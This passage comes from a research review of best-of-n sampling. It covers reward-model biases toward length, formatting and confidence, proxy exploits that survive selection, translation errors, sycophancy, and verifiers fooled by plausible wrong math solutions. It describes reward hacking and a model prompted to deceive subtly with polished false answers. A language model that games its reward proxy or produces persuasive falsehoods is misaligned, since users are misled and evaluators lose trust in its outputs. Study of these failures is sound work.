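Developers now train many reward models on data chosen to remove the preference for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models and an older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. The first test used school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect solution, a correct solution of similar length, and a correct solution rewritten to be almost three times as long. The second measured the correlation between score and length among 64 candidates for each of 512 general prompts from AlpacaEval. The last column applies the rule above to these correlations.

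| Reward model | Prefers short correct solution to incorrect one | Prefers long correct solution to incorrect one | Correlation with length, same prompt | Estimated drift at n = 64, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.168 | +0.39 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.134 | +0.31 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.088 | +0.21 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.065 | +0.15 |
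| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 | −0.14 |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the short solutions but usually chose correctly when the correct solution was long. The newer models instead rejected more correct solutions when they were wordy. But three of the four still gave slightly higher scores to longer answers on general prompts. These results are compatible, because the long mathematics solutions were padded versions of complete solutions, while the longer of two ordinary answers may contain more information.

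*PiKa* uses Skywork-Llama-8B as its reward model, and the correlation there appears to have been about twice as high. A length preference measured with one set of prompts and one base model therefore doesn't reliably predict the preference with different prompts and a different base model.

The study also shows why the correlation must be calculated within prompts. Pooling candidates from all prompts gave an average correlation, ignoring signs, of 0.316, compared with 0.10 within prompts. Some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores, which raises the pooled figure but does not affect which candidate wins. An earlier correction method reduced the pooled correlation to 0.037, so a developer who checked only that figure would think the problem had gone away, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.116, slightly higher than before.

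Other biases could change the style of selected answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made the reward models choose it over an incorrect one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Best-of-n should therefore favor confident wording when candidates differ in how confident they sound. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models chose it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they had judged correctly without the suggestion.

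Fein and colleagues also report a bias toward the styles of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each text was under one model than under a panel of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but one reached 0.37. The texts came from 24 models, whereas best-of-n candidates all come from one, so the effect on selection is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

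### Off-target change at n = 8

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) directly tests for unintended change. The paper is mainly about training a model to imitate best-of-n, but it also compares the trained models with best-of-8 itself. The base model was Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned for either short dialogues or summaries. The researchers used estimated KL divergence and average length to measure off-target change, meaning change in properties they weren't trying to improve.

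Best-of-8 hardly changed the average length. Without ties, its output scores higher on the proxy than a random base sample 8/9 of the time, or about 89%. Models trained with DPO or IPO, a related method, nearly doubled the average length at win rates comparable to that of the imitation method. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these differences well, so reporting only KL would have hidden an obvious change in length.

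The reward model was the same DeBERTa model that Fein and colleagues later tested. Their correlation of 0.168 implies an expected drift of only about 0.24 standard deviations at n = 8, which fits the small change in length. The dialogue data also excluded responses of 500 characters or more, which may have left little variation in length among the base model's outputs.

Much of the length increase after training may have had little to do with the reward model. IPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it can do this by lowering both but lowering the rejected one more. The lost probability shifts to other answers, which tended to be very long in these experiments. Best-of-n has no such mechanism. Reinforcement learning can also lengthen answers greatly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports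 PPO runs in which answers approached the maximum length the model could generate.

### Drift from better answers and drift from exploits

A change in length or format doesn't show whether selection has found better answers or exploited the proxy. The answer about the blue sky that also explains red sunsets is longer than the two-sentence one and arguably better, but another answer could reach the same length by repeating the question and adding a summary.

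A length-matched comparison helps to show whether longer answers are actually better or the proxy just favors length. For each winner, we find fresh base samples for the same prompt with nearly the same length, and compare their quality with the winner's using a judge that doesn't reward length. In an invented example, 50% of random base samples are correct, 60% of winners are correct, and the winners are 40% longer. If 57% of the length-matched base samples are correct, then 7 of the 10 points of improvement are associated with length and the other 3 are not. If only 50% of them are correct, the longer answers are no better, and it is a mistake for the proxy to favor them for their length. The comparison can't prove that length causes the improvement, because longer answers may differ in other ways.

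Reward models can be tested in a similar way before they are used for selection. *Bias Fitting* splits preference pairs into those where the better answer is longer and those where the worse answer is longer. A reward model that always scored the longer answer higher would get every pair in the first group right and every pair in the second wrong. *RM-Bench* (2024) pairs concise correct answers with wordy incorrect ones, and finds that reward models that do well on these pairs tend to produce language models with less length bias.

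AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate how often a system would win if both answers had the same length. Fein and colleagues warn that because this adjustment is fitted across all prompts together, it may be wrong for the candidates for any particular prompt.

They also tried removing the length preference from the reward models. They subtracted each model's average internal activity on short answers from its average on long answers, then removed the component in the resulting direction before the model computed its score. With 64 candidates per mathematics problem, this raised the accuracy of the DeBERTa model's selections from 32.8% to 36.4%, so part of its preference for length had been leading it to select wrong answers. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points for the four newer models, whose scores had almost no correlation with length on these problems.

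Format is easier to isolate, because we can remove bold text without changing a word. Zhang and colleagues did this for several public reward models and found that the models' preferences varied widely. FsfairX scored the version with bold text higher 95.5% of the time, but the version with emojis higher only 15% of the time. Selecting outputs with FsfairX should therefore make bold text more common and emojis rarer.

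In another example, GPT-4 compared two solutions to a trigonometry problem, both of which found the correct length of a building's shadow, 148.51 meters. It ranked the first solution below the second, but reversed the ranking when the first had bold headings. This isn't clearly a mistake, because bold headings can make a solution easier to read, but the same preference could also lead GPT-4 to rank a wrong solution above a correct one.

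### Ordinary answers with a recognizable manner

Drift is hard to see in a single answer. The 570-character average in *AlpacaFarm* is twice the base model's, but it is only about 100 words, a normal length for a paragraph. Bold text also reveals little. With the shares measured by Zhang and colleagues, someone who guessed "selected" whenever an answer had bold text would be right about 54.6% of the time. The change in the share of bold answers amounts to a KL divergence of 0.017 nats, less than a tenth of the total for best-of-2.

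A collection of selected answers is easier to recognize than a single one, because pooling reduces the noise but not the drift. If the share of bold answers is 42.8% without selection and 51.9% with it, about 200 answers are enough to distinguish them 90% of the time. Combining features also helps. Five independent features that each shift by 0.2 standard deviations are as easy to detect together as one feature that shifts by 0.45, so they require a fifth as many answers as any one of them alone. Someone who reads a few dozen selected answers in a row may therefore notice that they are all rather long, confident and full of lists, even if no single answer looks wrong.

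A recognizable style doesn't prove that outputs were selected, because a different base model or an instruction to use headings and lists can produce the same style. Measuring how much of the style was present before selection requires samples from the base model for the same prompts, drawn with the same settings.

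## What human readers notice

A program can detect changes in length, format or surprisal that a person would miss. To find out what people notice, a study has to ask them, and the result depends on which question it asks:

- Which of two outputs is better?
- Is the output fluent?
- Does it contain an error?
- Does it look like an ordinary sample from the base model?

Only the last question is about how unusual an output looks, and the answers to the others are a poor substitute. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), paid raters scored summaries of Reddit posts on several seven-point scales. Coherence meant how easy a summary was to read on its own, and accuracy meant how well its statements matched the post. These three summaries came from language models or people, without best-of-n selection.

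| Summary | Coherence | Accuracy | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do", for a post about a forgotten work schedule | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| A summary of the same post that has the writer scheduled for the wrong week, when in fact she had no shifts at all | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| A human-written summary of a post about dating, which calls the feelings "obviously mutual" although the writer was unsure | 7 | 4 | 6 |

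All three summaries are perfectly clear, but the least accurate one got the highest overall score. In another case, four of seven raters preferred a summary with a false statement to an accurate one that missed the point of the post.

An output can also be atypical for the model without seeming odd to a reader. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected 64 answers from OpenAI's web-browsing system to the question "What does a wedding look like?". The answer with the highest reward-model score, which best-of-64 would have returned, noted that there is no typical American wedding, as did only one of the other 63.

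Preference scores give some information about how ordinary selected outputs look to readers. If readers prefer a selected output to an ordinary one 68% of the time, they could identify the selected output at least that often by guessing that it is the one they prefer. But readers may be able to tell the two apart even when the score is 50%. If half of the selected outputs were brilliant and the other half were gibberish, readers would prefer the selected output half the time and could still recognize every one.

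### Summaries selected by reward models and by word overlap

Stiennon's team ran one of the earliest studies of how people judge best-of-n outputs as n grows. They generated up to 2,048 summaries per post with a 1.3-billion-parameter base model trained on human-written summaries. They then selected among these using either one of three reward models or ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Raters compared the selected summaries with human-written ones.

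Readers' preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked at a smaller n, and at a substantially lower level, than their preference for those selected by any of the reward models. It also seemed to fall much faster after the peak. Yet without ties, all four selections would have the same KL divergence at n = 2,048, about 6.6 nats.

The base model's probabilities did not predict raters' preferences well. Given two summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raters preferred the more probable one about 59% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 69% of the time. For summaries from a larger model trained with reinforcement learning, they preferred the more probable one only 48% of the time.

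These comparisons don't reveal whether raters could have recognized selection, because each selected summary appeared beside a human-written one instead of an ordinary sample.

### Over-optimized summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also printed summaries from a model they had deliberately overtrained with reinforcement learning, to a KL divergence of about 250 nats. Its summary of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics complains about a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. Several other summaries repeat the misspelled verb, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a closing "pls halp". The researchers call the text low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but note that it still reflects the rough gist of each post. A reader would nonetheless see at once that something had gone wrong.

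Best-of-n at n = 2,048 stays much closer to the base model. The task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. Spread over 48 tokens, 250 nats would make each token about 180 times as likely as under the base model, on geometric average, compared with about 15% more likely for best-of-2,048. If the base model wrote a summary in this broken style once in 10 million samples, best-of-2,048 would return one at most 0.02% of the time.

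The selected summaries were probably much easier to read. Every model that raters scored for coherence got high scores, including the kind of base model used for best-of-n. A summary can therefore read well and still lose to a human-written one because it is inaccurate or leaves something out.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce broken text. When it reached the same average reward as best-of-n, raters judged the two methods' summaries to be similar in quality, although the trained model had a higher KL divergence from the base model.

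The study also found a proxy error that would be much harder to see. When "What should I do?" was added to the end of summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the altered version 66% of the time. The addition was wrong because the writers weren't asking for advice. But it is a natural ending for summaries of many other Reddit posts, so only a reader who checked the original post would object.

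### WebGPT's human comparisons

Nakano's team found that raters preferred the best of 64 answers from their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Raters preferred a version trained with reinforcement learning to that single answer 58% of the time. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to answers written by people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

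A rough calculation estimates the improvement that OpenAI saw at n = 4. If the log odds of winning grow in proportion to the expected maximum of n normal draws, a 68% win rate at n = 64 implies about 58% at n = 4 and 64% at n = 16. The paper's main evaluations also used best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64, but with models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters respectively, so they don't isolate the effect of n.

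Someone who saw the reward-model scores could tell a best-of-64 answer from a fresh sample 98.5% of the time, because the fresh sample scores higher only once in 65 attempts. The raters picked the best-of-64 answer only 68% of the time, but they were looking for the better answer and might have picked it more often if asked which one had been selected.

The comparison with Reddit also shows how hard it is to hide where an answer came from. The researchers removed WebGPT's citations and hired new raters who had not seen the detailed instructions. The researchers still considered this comparison less well blinded than the one with their own human writers, because WebGPT's style differed from Reddit's.

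Errors were harder for raters to judge than overall quality. In the comparisons with cited sources, raters checked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, but did not research the facts themselves. Each comparison took about ten minutes. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether WebGPT made up fewer facts than its predecessor, because raters struggled to spot subtle fabrications. A high preference score can therefore reflect false answers that persuade readers.

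### Fluency of selected and steered text

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2 toward a chosen topic or tone by changing its internal activity at each step. For comparison, they also sampled ten texts without steering and kept those that best matched the target, which meant the top three for topics and only the best for other tasks. Three annotators rated the fluency of each text from 1 to 5, as a separate question.

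| Target | Single sample | Selected from ten | Steered | Steered and selected from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 3.60 | 3.68 | 3.39 | 3.52 |
| Positive or negative tone | 3.54 | 3.65 | 2.79 | 3.29 |
| Clickbait style | 3.46 | 3.25 | 2.85 | 2.97 |

The results for tone are the most useful, because selection and steering produced the intended tone about equally often. Annotators found it in 19.3% of single samples, 41.5% of selected texts and 39.6% of steered texts. Steering lowered fluency by 0.75 points, while selection gave an apparent gain of 0.11. With 90 texts per method, the standard error of a difference is roughly 0.16 points, so the gain from selection could easily be noise.

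The selection procedure discarded repetitive texts, which may have helped its fluency scores. Selection raised the share of texts on the intended topic only from 11.1% to 15.8%, while steering raised it to 46.9%. But steering can make a model produce text it would otherwise almost never write. At a high setting for science, a passage about potatoes turned into the word "experiment" repeated over and over.

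Perplexity doesn't always predict how fluent people find a text. Dathathri and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 trained with reinforcement learning to write positive text. Its texts had an average perplexity of 217 under a separate language model, compared with 42 for ordinary GPT-2 samples, but people rated their fluency only slightly lower, at 3.31 compared with 3.54. In *LingGen* (2024), a study of controlled text generation, the system that people rated most fluent did not have the lowest perplexity.

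*Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) comes closer to measuring ordinariness. Its annotators compared chatbot replies on "humanness" and on whether they had the intended style. But a reply can seem more human than the model's usual ones, and a high humanness score would then suggest that the reply is unusual for that model.

### Errors that survive in selected translations

Machine translation is useful for studying how selection affects errors, because professional translators can mark each error. Translation researchers often use best-of-n under another name. They draw many candidates and keep the one that a quality-estimation model scores highest. The model scores each candidate against the source text, so it doesn't need a human translation. A related method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, chooses the candidate that a metric rates as most similar, on average, to the other candidates.

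*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) had nine professional translators mark the errors in translations. A major error counted for 5 points, a minor one for 1, and a minor punctuation error for 0.1. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag used a similar scoring system for six language pairs. They drew 128 candidates per passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro, selected among them with various metrics, and compared the results with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

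Selection by a single metric generally did not beat greedy decoding. In four cases, human raters judged the selected translations significantly worse, even though those translations scored significantly better on other metrics. Accuracy fell for most language pairs. The table below gives average error points (lower is better) for greedy decoding and for best-of-128 selection with MetricX-QE, a quality-estimation model.

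| Text | Fluency errors, greedy | Fluency errors, best-of-128 | Accuracy errors, greedy | Accuracy errors, best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 2.14 |
| English–German reviews | 0.57 | 0.70 | 2.32 | 1.47 |
| English–German social media | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| English–German speech | 1.21 | 0.34 | 1.77 | 1.66 |
| Chinese–English news | 0.29 | 0.36 | 3.03 | 3.39 |
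| Chinese–English reviews | 0.51 | 0.18 | 1.23 | 2.20 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.38 | 2.46 |

Accuracy errors increased in five of the seven rows. Each language pair had only 400 passages, divided among several kinds of text, so the change in any single row may be noise. But the Chinese reviews show how selection can make a translation smoother but less faithful.

One of the errors came from a story about an online order. The buyer phones to ask whether it has shipped, and the seller says it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with either of two metrics chose a translation in which the seller doesn't "have it in stock yet". The rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy errors but only 1 for fluency, the same as the greedy translation's fluency penalty. Someone reading only the English would have no reason to suspect the mistake.

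Kovacs and colleagues suggest that such errors occur because some metrics compare candidates only with each other, not with the source. A fluent mistake that many candidates share can then be selected, and such a mistake would be typical of the base model.

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, got a more favorable result for English-to-Japanese translation. They used a quality-estimation model to choose among up to 1,024 candidates from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 passages per model size, with and without selection. The average rating rose from 45.7 to 62.2 for the smallest model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest, while human translations scored 73.5.

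The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Tan's team compared selected outputs with single random samples, which is the right comparison for measuring how selection changes the base model's outputs. Greedy decoding is a harder baseline to beat because it avoids many of the unlikely word choices that make random samples worse. The studies also used different models, metrics and languages.

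Best-of-n selection worked badly for English-to-Icelandic translation with all but the largest Qwen model. Word-overlap scores dropped sharply even though neural metric scores kept rising with n. Tan and colleagues found that the selected translations often mixed in other languages, such as Chinese. Anyone who reads Icelandic would notice these errors immediately. But the smaller models wrote poor Icelandic even without selection, so a translation could look broken to a reader and still be fairly typical of its model.

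### Using language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many studies use a language model or a learned metric as the judge. This is risky when the judge resembles the model that selected the outputs. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls the problem metric interference and cites evidence that selecting translations with neural metrics inflates their scores and makes the metrics agree less with people. It also notes that language-model judges tend to favor outputs from their own model family. This bias matters less when comparing a selected output with an ordinary sample, because both come from the same base model. Errors that the judge shares with the reward model are a bigger concern, because they would hide the outputs a study is meant to find.

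The translation experiments show that choosing a different judge doesn't always solve this. Selecting with several metrics at once did help. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates by each metric and kept the one with the best average rank, and human raters found the resulting translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding. In the online order example, two other metrics scored the false translation lower than the greedy one, so combining metrics led to a different choice.

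An automatic judge can work well under mild selection. In the WebGPT experiments, a second reward model trained on separate comparisons predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected its predictions to be too high at larger n.

A study should check its judge against human raters on outputs selected at the largest n it uses, because agreement on ordinary samples isn't enough. In the summary experiments, ROUGE agreed with raters 57% of the time on samples from a 6.7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and 50% afterwards. The raters' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to about 60%, which suggests that the later pairs were harder to judge and that ROUGE's decline was not entirely due to a fault in the metric.

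To find errors, the judge also needs something to check the output against, such as the source text or a verified answer. A judge that sees only a fluent translation can miss mistranslations, just like a reader who doesn't know the original language.

### A blinded test of ordinariness

None of these experiments had people judge whether a selected output looked like an ordinary sample, but a direct test would be simple. Few people know what a particular model usually writes, so for each prompt, a reader would first see five ordinary samples, labeled as such. The reader would then see one more answer, equally likely to be a best-of-n winner or a fresh ordinary sample, and say which it is. Each judgment should use a different prompt, and readers shouldn't learn whether they were right, or they might gradually pick up the reward model's preferences.

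Someone who can't tell the difference will be right half the time. The number of judgments needed depends on how much better than chance readers do. The following numbers of judgments give a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| True share of correct guesses | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1,050 |
| 60% | 260 |
| 70% | 60 |

A failure to detect a difference is informative only if the study is large enough. If readers were right half the time in 260 judgments, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would run from about 44% to 56%. With 1,050 judgments, it would run from about 47% to 53%, which would rule out all but a small visible difference.

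Two controls would show whether the test works. Readers should do no better than chance when a random score selects the winners, and very well when the winners are replaced with obviously strange text, such as the over-optimized Reddit summaries.

Readers may also recognize winners simply because they are better. To check this, a separate group could compare the quality of each winner with that of an ordinary sample. If the first group still recognizes winners that the second group rated no better than ordinary samples, the first group must be noticing something else, such as length or format. Repeating the test with ordinary samples of the same length as the winners would help show whether readers are noticing length.

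Testing whether readers notice exploits takes far more data. Experts would first have to identify which winners scored highly because of an error in the proxy. Detecting a 60% success rate takes 260 judgments, split between 130 exploits and 130 ordinary samples. If 10% of winners were exploits, researchers would need about 1,300 winners to find 130 exploits. The experts would have to check facts carefully to identify them, because counting only obvious failures as exploits would make exploits seem easy to spot.

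Running the same test on a language model would cost little and would help find differences worth showing to people. But people may not notice the differences it finds, which is also true of a trained classifier. They may also notice differences the model misses, so its failure would show that winners look ordinary to people only if its judgments had matched those of human readers on a sample of the same outputs.

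## Whether outputs that exploit the proxy stand out

A reward model ranked a clear but wrong solution to the laundry problem first out of 1,000 candidates. The over-optimized Reddit summaries also earned high scores, but anyone could see that they were broken. Best-of-n found the laundry solution, while the broken summaries came from reinforcement learning. There is a general argument that exploits found by best-of-n will usually blend in:

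1. Every candidate is an ordinary draw from the base model.
2. Among n candidates, an exploit is unlikely to appear unless the base model writes it about once in n samples or more often.
3. The exploits that the base model writes most often are fluent.
4. Fluent errors usually escape notice.

If all four premises are true, most exploits that best-of-n returns will pass as normal answers. The first two follow almost directly from how best-of-n works, although both have exceptions. Whether the other two hold depends on the base model, the reward model and the reader.

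### A common exploit and a rare one

Suppose a reward model overrates two kinds of answer to a question. One is a polished false answer, which the base model writes once in 200 samples, and the other is a nonsense string, which the base model writes once in 10 million. The nonsense string scores highest, the polished false answer comes second, and everything else scores lower.

The nonsense string wins whenever it is among the n candidates, and the polished answer wins if it appears and the nonsense string doesn't.

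| n | Polished false answer wins | Nonsense string wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 39% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 90% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 37% | 63% |

The reward model makes its worst error on the nonsense string, but best-of-n rarely selects that string at practical values of n. Best-of-n selects the polished answer more than half the time when n is between about 140 and about 6.9 million. At n = 10 million, answers of 500 tokens would require generating 5 billion tokens for one prompt.

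A service that ran best-of-1,000 on a million such prompts would still return about 100 nonsense strings and about 993,000 polished false answers. Users would probably report the nonsense first, so a developer who relied on complaints could easily conclude that the reward model's main problem was giving nonsense high scores.

All of this depends on the two invented frequencies. Most objections to the argument are reasons why real frequencies might differ.

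### When ordinary draws look broken

A weak base model often writes broken text without any selection. Khalaf and colleagues sampled 60,000 summaries of a Reddit post about dating from a version of Pythia, a small open model. One of the three they print begins "Teenage dating syndrome. Don't know-how-to- avoid it." If 5% of a model's answers are broken, 99.4% of sets of 100 candidates contain at least one broken answer. If the reward model scored broken text highest, selection would return it almost every time. Even someone familiar with the model could tell the winners from ordinary samples about 97% of the time by guessing "selected" whenever the text was broken.

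Best-of-n can select an output that is obviously broken even though such text is common in the base model's samples. This requires a reward model that scores broken text highly, which is less likely if it was trained on samples from the same base model, because those include many broken answers that people rated badly. The risk is greater if the reward model was trained on a better model's outputs, which rarely include broken text. The risk shrinks as base models improve, because fewer candidates are broken.

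The premise also fails if selection takes place during writing. Suppose a system writes a 20-sentence answer by sampling ten versions of each sentence and keeping the best before moving on. This generates as much text as best-of-10 on whole answers, but it can make an answer up to 10^20 times as likely as under the base model, compared with a limit of 10 times for best-of-10. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, limit their theory to independent, complete samples. They suggest that methods which repeatedly steer the text toward high scores may amplify errors more. Training a model on its own winners and sampling from the result also removes the limit, since the candidates no longer come from the original model.

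### Many kinds of nonsense

The limit on rare exploits applies to each exploit separately, but there may be many of them. If 10,000 different nonsense strings each have a base frequency of 1 in 10 million, and all of them outscore every sensible answer, their combined frequency is 1 in 1,000. Best-of-1,000 would then return nonsense 63% of the time, even though each individual string is unlikely to appear.

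The argument needs strange exploits of all kinds, taken together, to be rare, which is easy to check by reading best-of-n winners. If none of 60 winners for different prompts is strange, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of winners are. Getting the same assurance from unselected samples at n = 100 would take about 6,000 samples with no strange ones among them, because strange outputs would have to make up less than about 0.05% of base samples.

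A clean result at n = 100 doesn't carry over to n = 10,000, where best-of-n can find outputs that are 100 times rarer. Very large n is therefore an exception to the argument. If sampling becomes cheap enough for someone to draw millions of candidates for a valuable problem, the candidates will usually include an output from a strange class with a frequency of one in a million, and that output will be selected if the reward model scores it highest. The argument is much safer for n in the hundreds or low thousands, though even there it depends on the class as a whole being rare.

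### Reward models that err most on strange text

Fluent exploits should be the most common kind because capable models mostly write fluent text. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers are broken, and the reward model greatly overrates 10% of the broken answers but only 0.5% of the fluent ones. Fluent exploits are then about 50 times as common as broken ones, even though a broken answer is 20 times as likely to be overrated.

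However, best-of-n selects the exploit with the highest score, not the most common one. Reward models learn mostly from ordinary text, so their errors could be largest on text unlike their training data. If the broken exploits in this example always outscore the fluent ones, best-of-n selects a broken one about 1% of the time at n = 100, 9.5% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000. Broken exploits therefore dominate the selected outputs at a much smaller n than in the example with the nonsense string.

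Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, looked for extreme scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. They scored 16,000 texts written by Meta's Llama 7B-chat and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of unusually high values. They also scored 30,000 strings of random tokens. Those scores skewed slightly toward high values, and one outlier might have indicated a longer tail.

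They then searched for high-scoring strings directly with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly replaces tokens in a string to raise its score. After 1,000 rounds, the best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts. That string's log probability under the chat model was about −1,340, so best-of-n would need roughly 10^582 samples to have a reasonable chance of drawing it.

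This string didn't get an especially high reward either. A model that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, the same as best-of-n with n of about 1.7 million, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues note that selecting for high scores among the chat model's own texts would raise the average far more at the same KL divergence.

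These tests are reassuring about one reward model, but the search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible strings, and a stronger search might find much higher scores. A sample of 16,000 texts is also too small to show much about outputs that the model writes once in a million attempts. The over-optimized Reddit summaries show that a reward model can give high scores to obviously broken text.

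### Persuasive false answers

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether readers notice fluent errors. Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a false belief. The study used Claude 1.3 and the preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Claude 2. Both are long out of date, so the study's percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

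One experiment measured how sycophancy changes as n grows. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, then selected among up to 32 of them with the Claude 2 preference model. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- giving warmer feedback on an argument when the user says they like it
- changing an answer to fit the user's guess
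- repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem

Selection had mixed effects. It reduced the second and third kinds, so the winners agreed with users' mistakes less often than ordinary samples did. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the preference model scored, the winners were even less sycophantic, which means that the standard preference model had ranked some sycophantic responses above better ones.

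Another experiment tested how convincing a selected false answer can be. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the Sun is yellow when viewed from space. For each one, they had the helpful-only model write 4,096 paragraphs arguing for the misconception and kept the one that scored highest with the preference model used to train that model. They compared this paragraph with truthful replies to a user who had stated the misconception.

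The Claude 2 preference model scored the false paragraph above a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for a full paragraph over a short sentence. When the truthful reply also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the false paragraph. But for the hardest eighth of the misconceptions, those to which Claude 2 gave the highest probability of being true, the false paragraph still scored higher 45% of the time.

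People did somewhat better than the premise suggests. Five crowdworkers compared each false paragraph with a full correction, without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. So readers often reject a fluent falsehood when they can see a good correction next to it. Someone who receives only the best-of-n output has no correction to compare it with, and would probably find the error harder to spot.

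The false paragraphs also came from a model that had been told its goal was to deceive people subtly, without obviously untrue statements. They were ordinary samples under that prompt, but a model asked a normal question might write them very rarely. The experiment shows that a polished false answer can beat the truth with a preference model and some readers, but not how often best-of-n would find one in normal use.

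The researchers also had the Claude 2 preference model choose among 4,096 responses from the model with the deceptive prompt. Selection made the responses more truthful overall, but for the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses still failed to refute the false claim. A selector that took a truthful response whenever one existed would have failed about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the preference model scored a false response above an available truthful one. This group had only about 33 misconceptions, so these figures are rough.

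Checking every answer with a capable AI model would expose many fluent errors. But a developer who has such a checker can use it during selection, and the errors that remain will then be the ones it misses. Finding a false claim also doesn't show that the output is unusual, since the base model may often make the same mistake.

### Correctness that rises and then falls

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found a clear case of selection going too far in school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, they introduced the GSM8K problems and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to solve them. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and used them to train a verifier, a model that predicts whether a solution is correct. The training labels depended only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning was labelled correct.

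With 6-billion-parameter models, the share of test problems solved rose until n reached 400 and then began to fall. The researchers say this is because larger searches are more likely to find "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The wrong solutions they include in the paper are mostly tidy and plausible.

In one problem, Cindy carries a math book and a science book that weigh 2 pounds each, a French book that weighs 4, an English book that weighs 3, and a history book that weighs twice as much as the English one. The total is 17 pounds. The solution chosen by the 6-billion-parameter verifier correctly doubles the English book's weight but leaves out the math and science books and gets 13. The solution chosen by the 175-billion-parameter verifier includes only one of the two 2-pound books and gets 15. Every line of both solutions is readable, and a reader would have to compare them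 with the question to find what is missing.

In another problem, Bob has $27,000 to spend on books for three schools, and 100 books cost $500. The solution chosen by the smaller verifier divides 27,000 by 500 to get 54, treats this as the number of books instead of the number of 100-book lots, and gives each school 18 books instead of 1,800. Other errors are much easier to spot. In a problem where Jeff and Brad share $100 and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, the smaller verifier's chosen solution gives Jeff $400.

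The verifier ranked each of these solutions highest among 100 candidates, and at that point increasing n still improved accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues also picked the examples partly for variety. The examples show mistakes that a verifier can miss, but these may not be the kind that became more common beyond n = 400.

The researchers also tried letting several of the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, instead of returning the top one. Voting worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200. Voting works well when right solutions agree on an answer and wrong ones give different answers. Its success at n = 3,200 therefore suggests that those later failures came from varied verifier mistakes, and that no single trick dominated the top of the ranking.

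On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the share of selected solutions that were correct also often rose and then fell as n grew. These experiments used small generators, including a 1.6-billion-parameter version of Zephyr, and selected solutions using weak classifiers trained on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

One variation used a scoring function designed to mislead. It combined a weak classifier's rating with the rating of a much stronger model or the true answer, and counted the second rating against the solution:

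(1 − ε) × weak rating − ε × strong rating.

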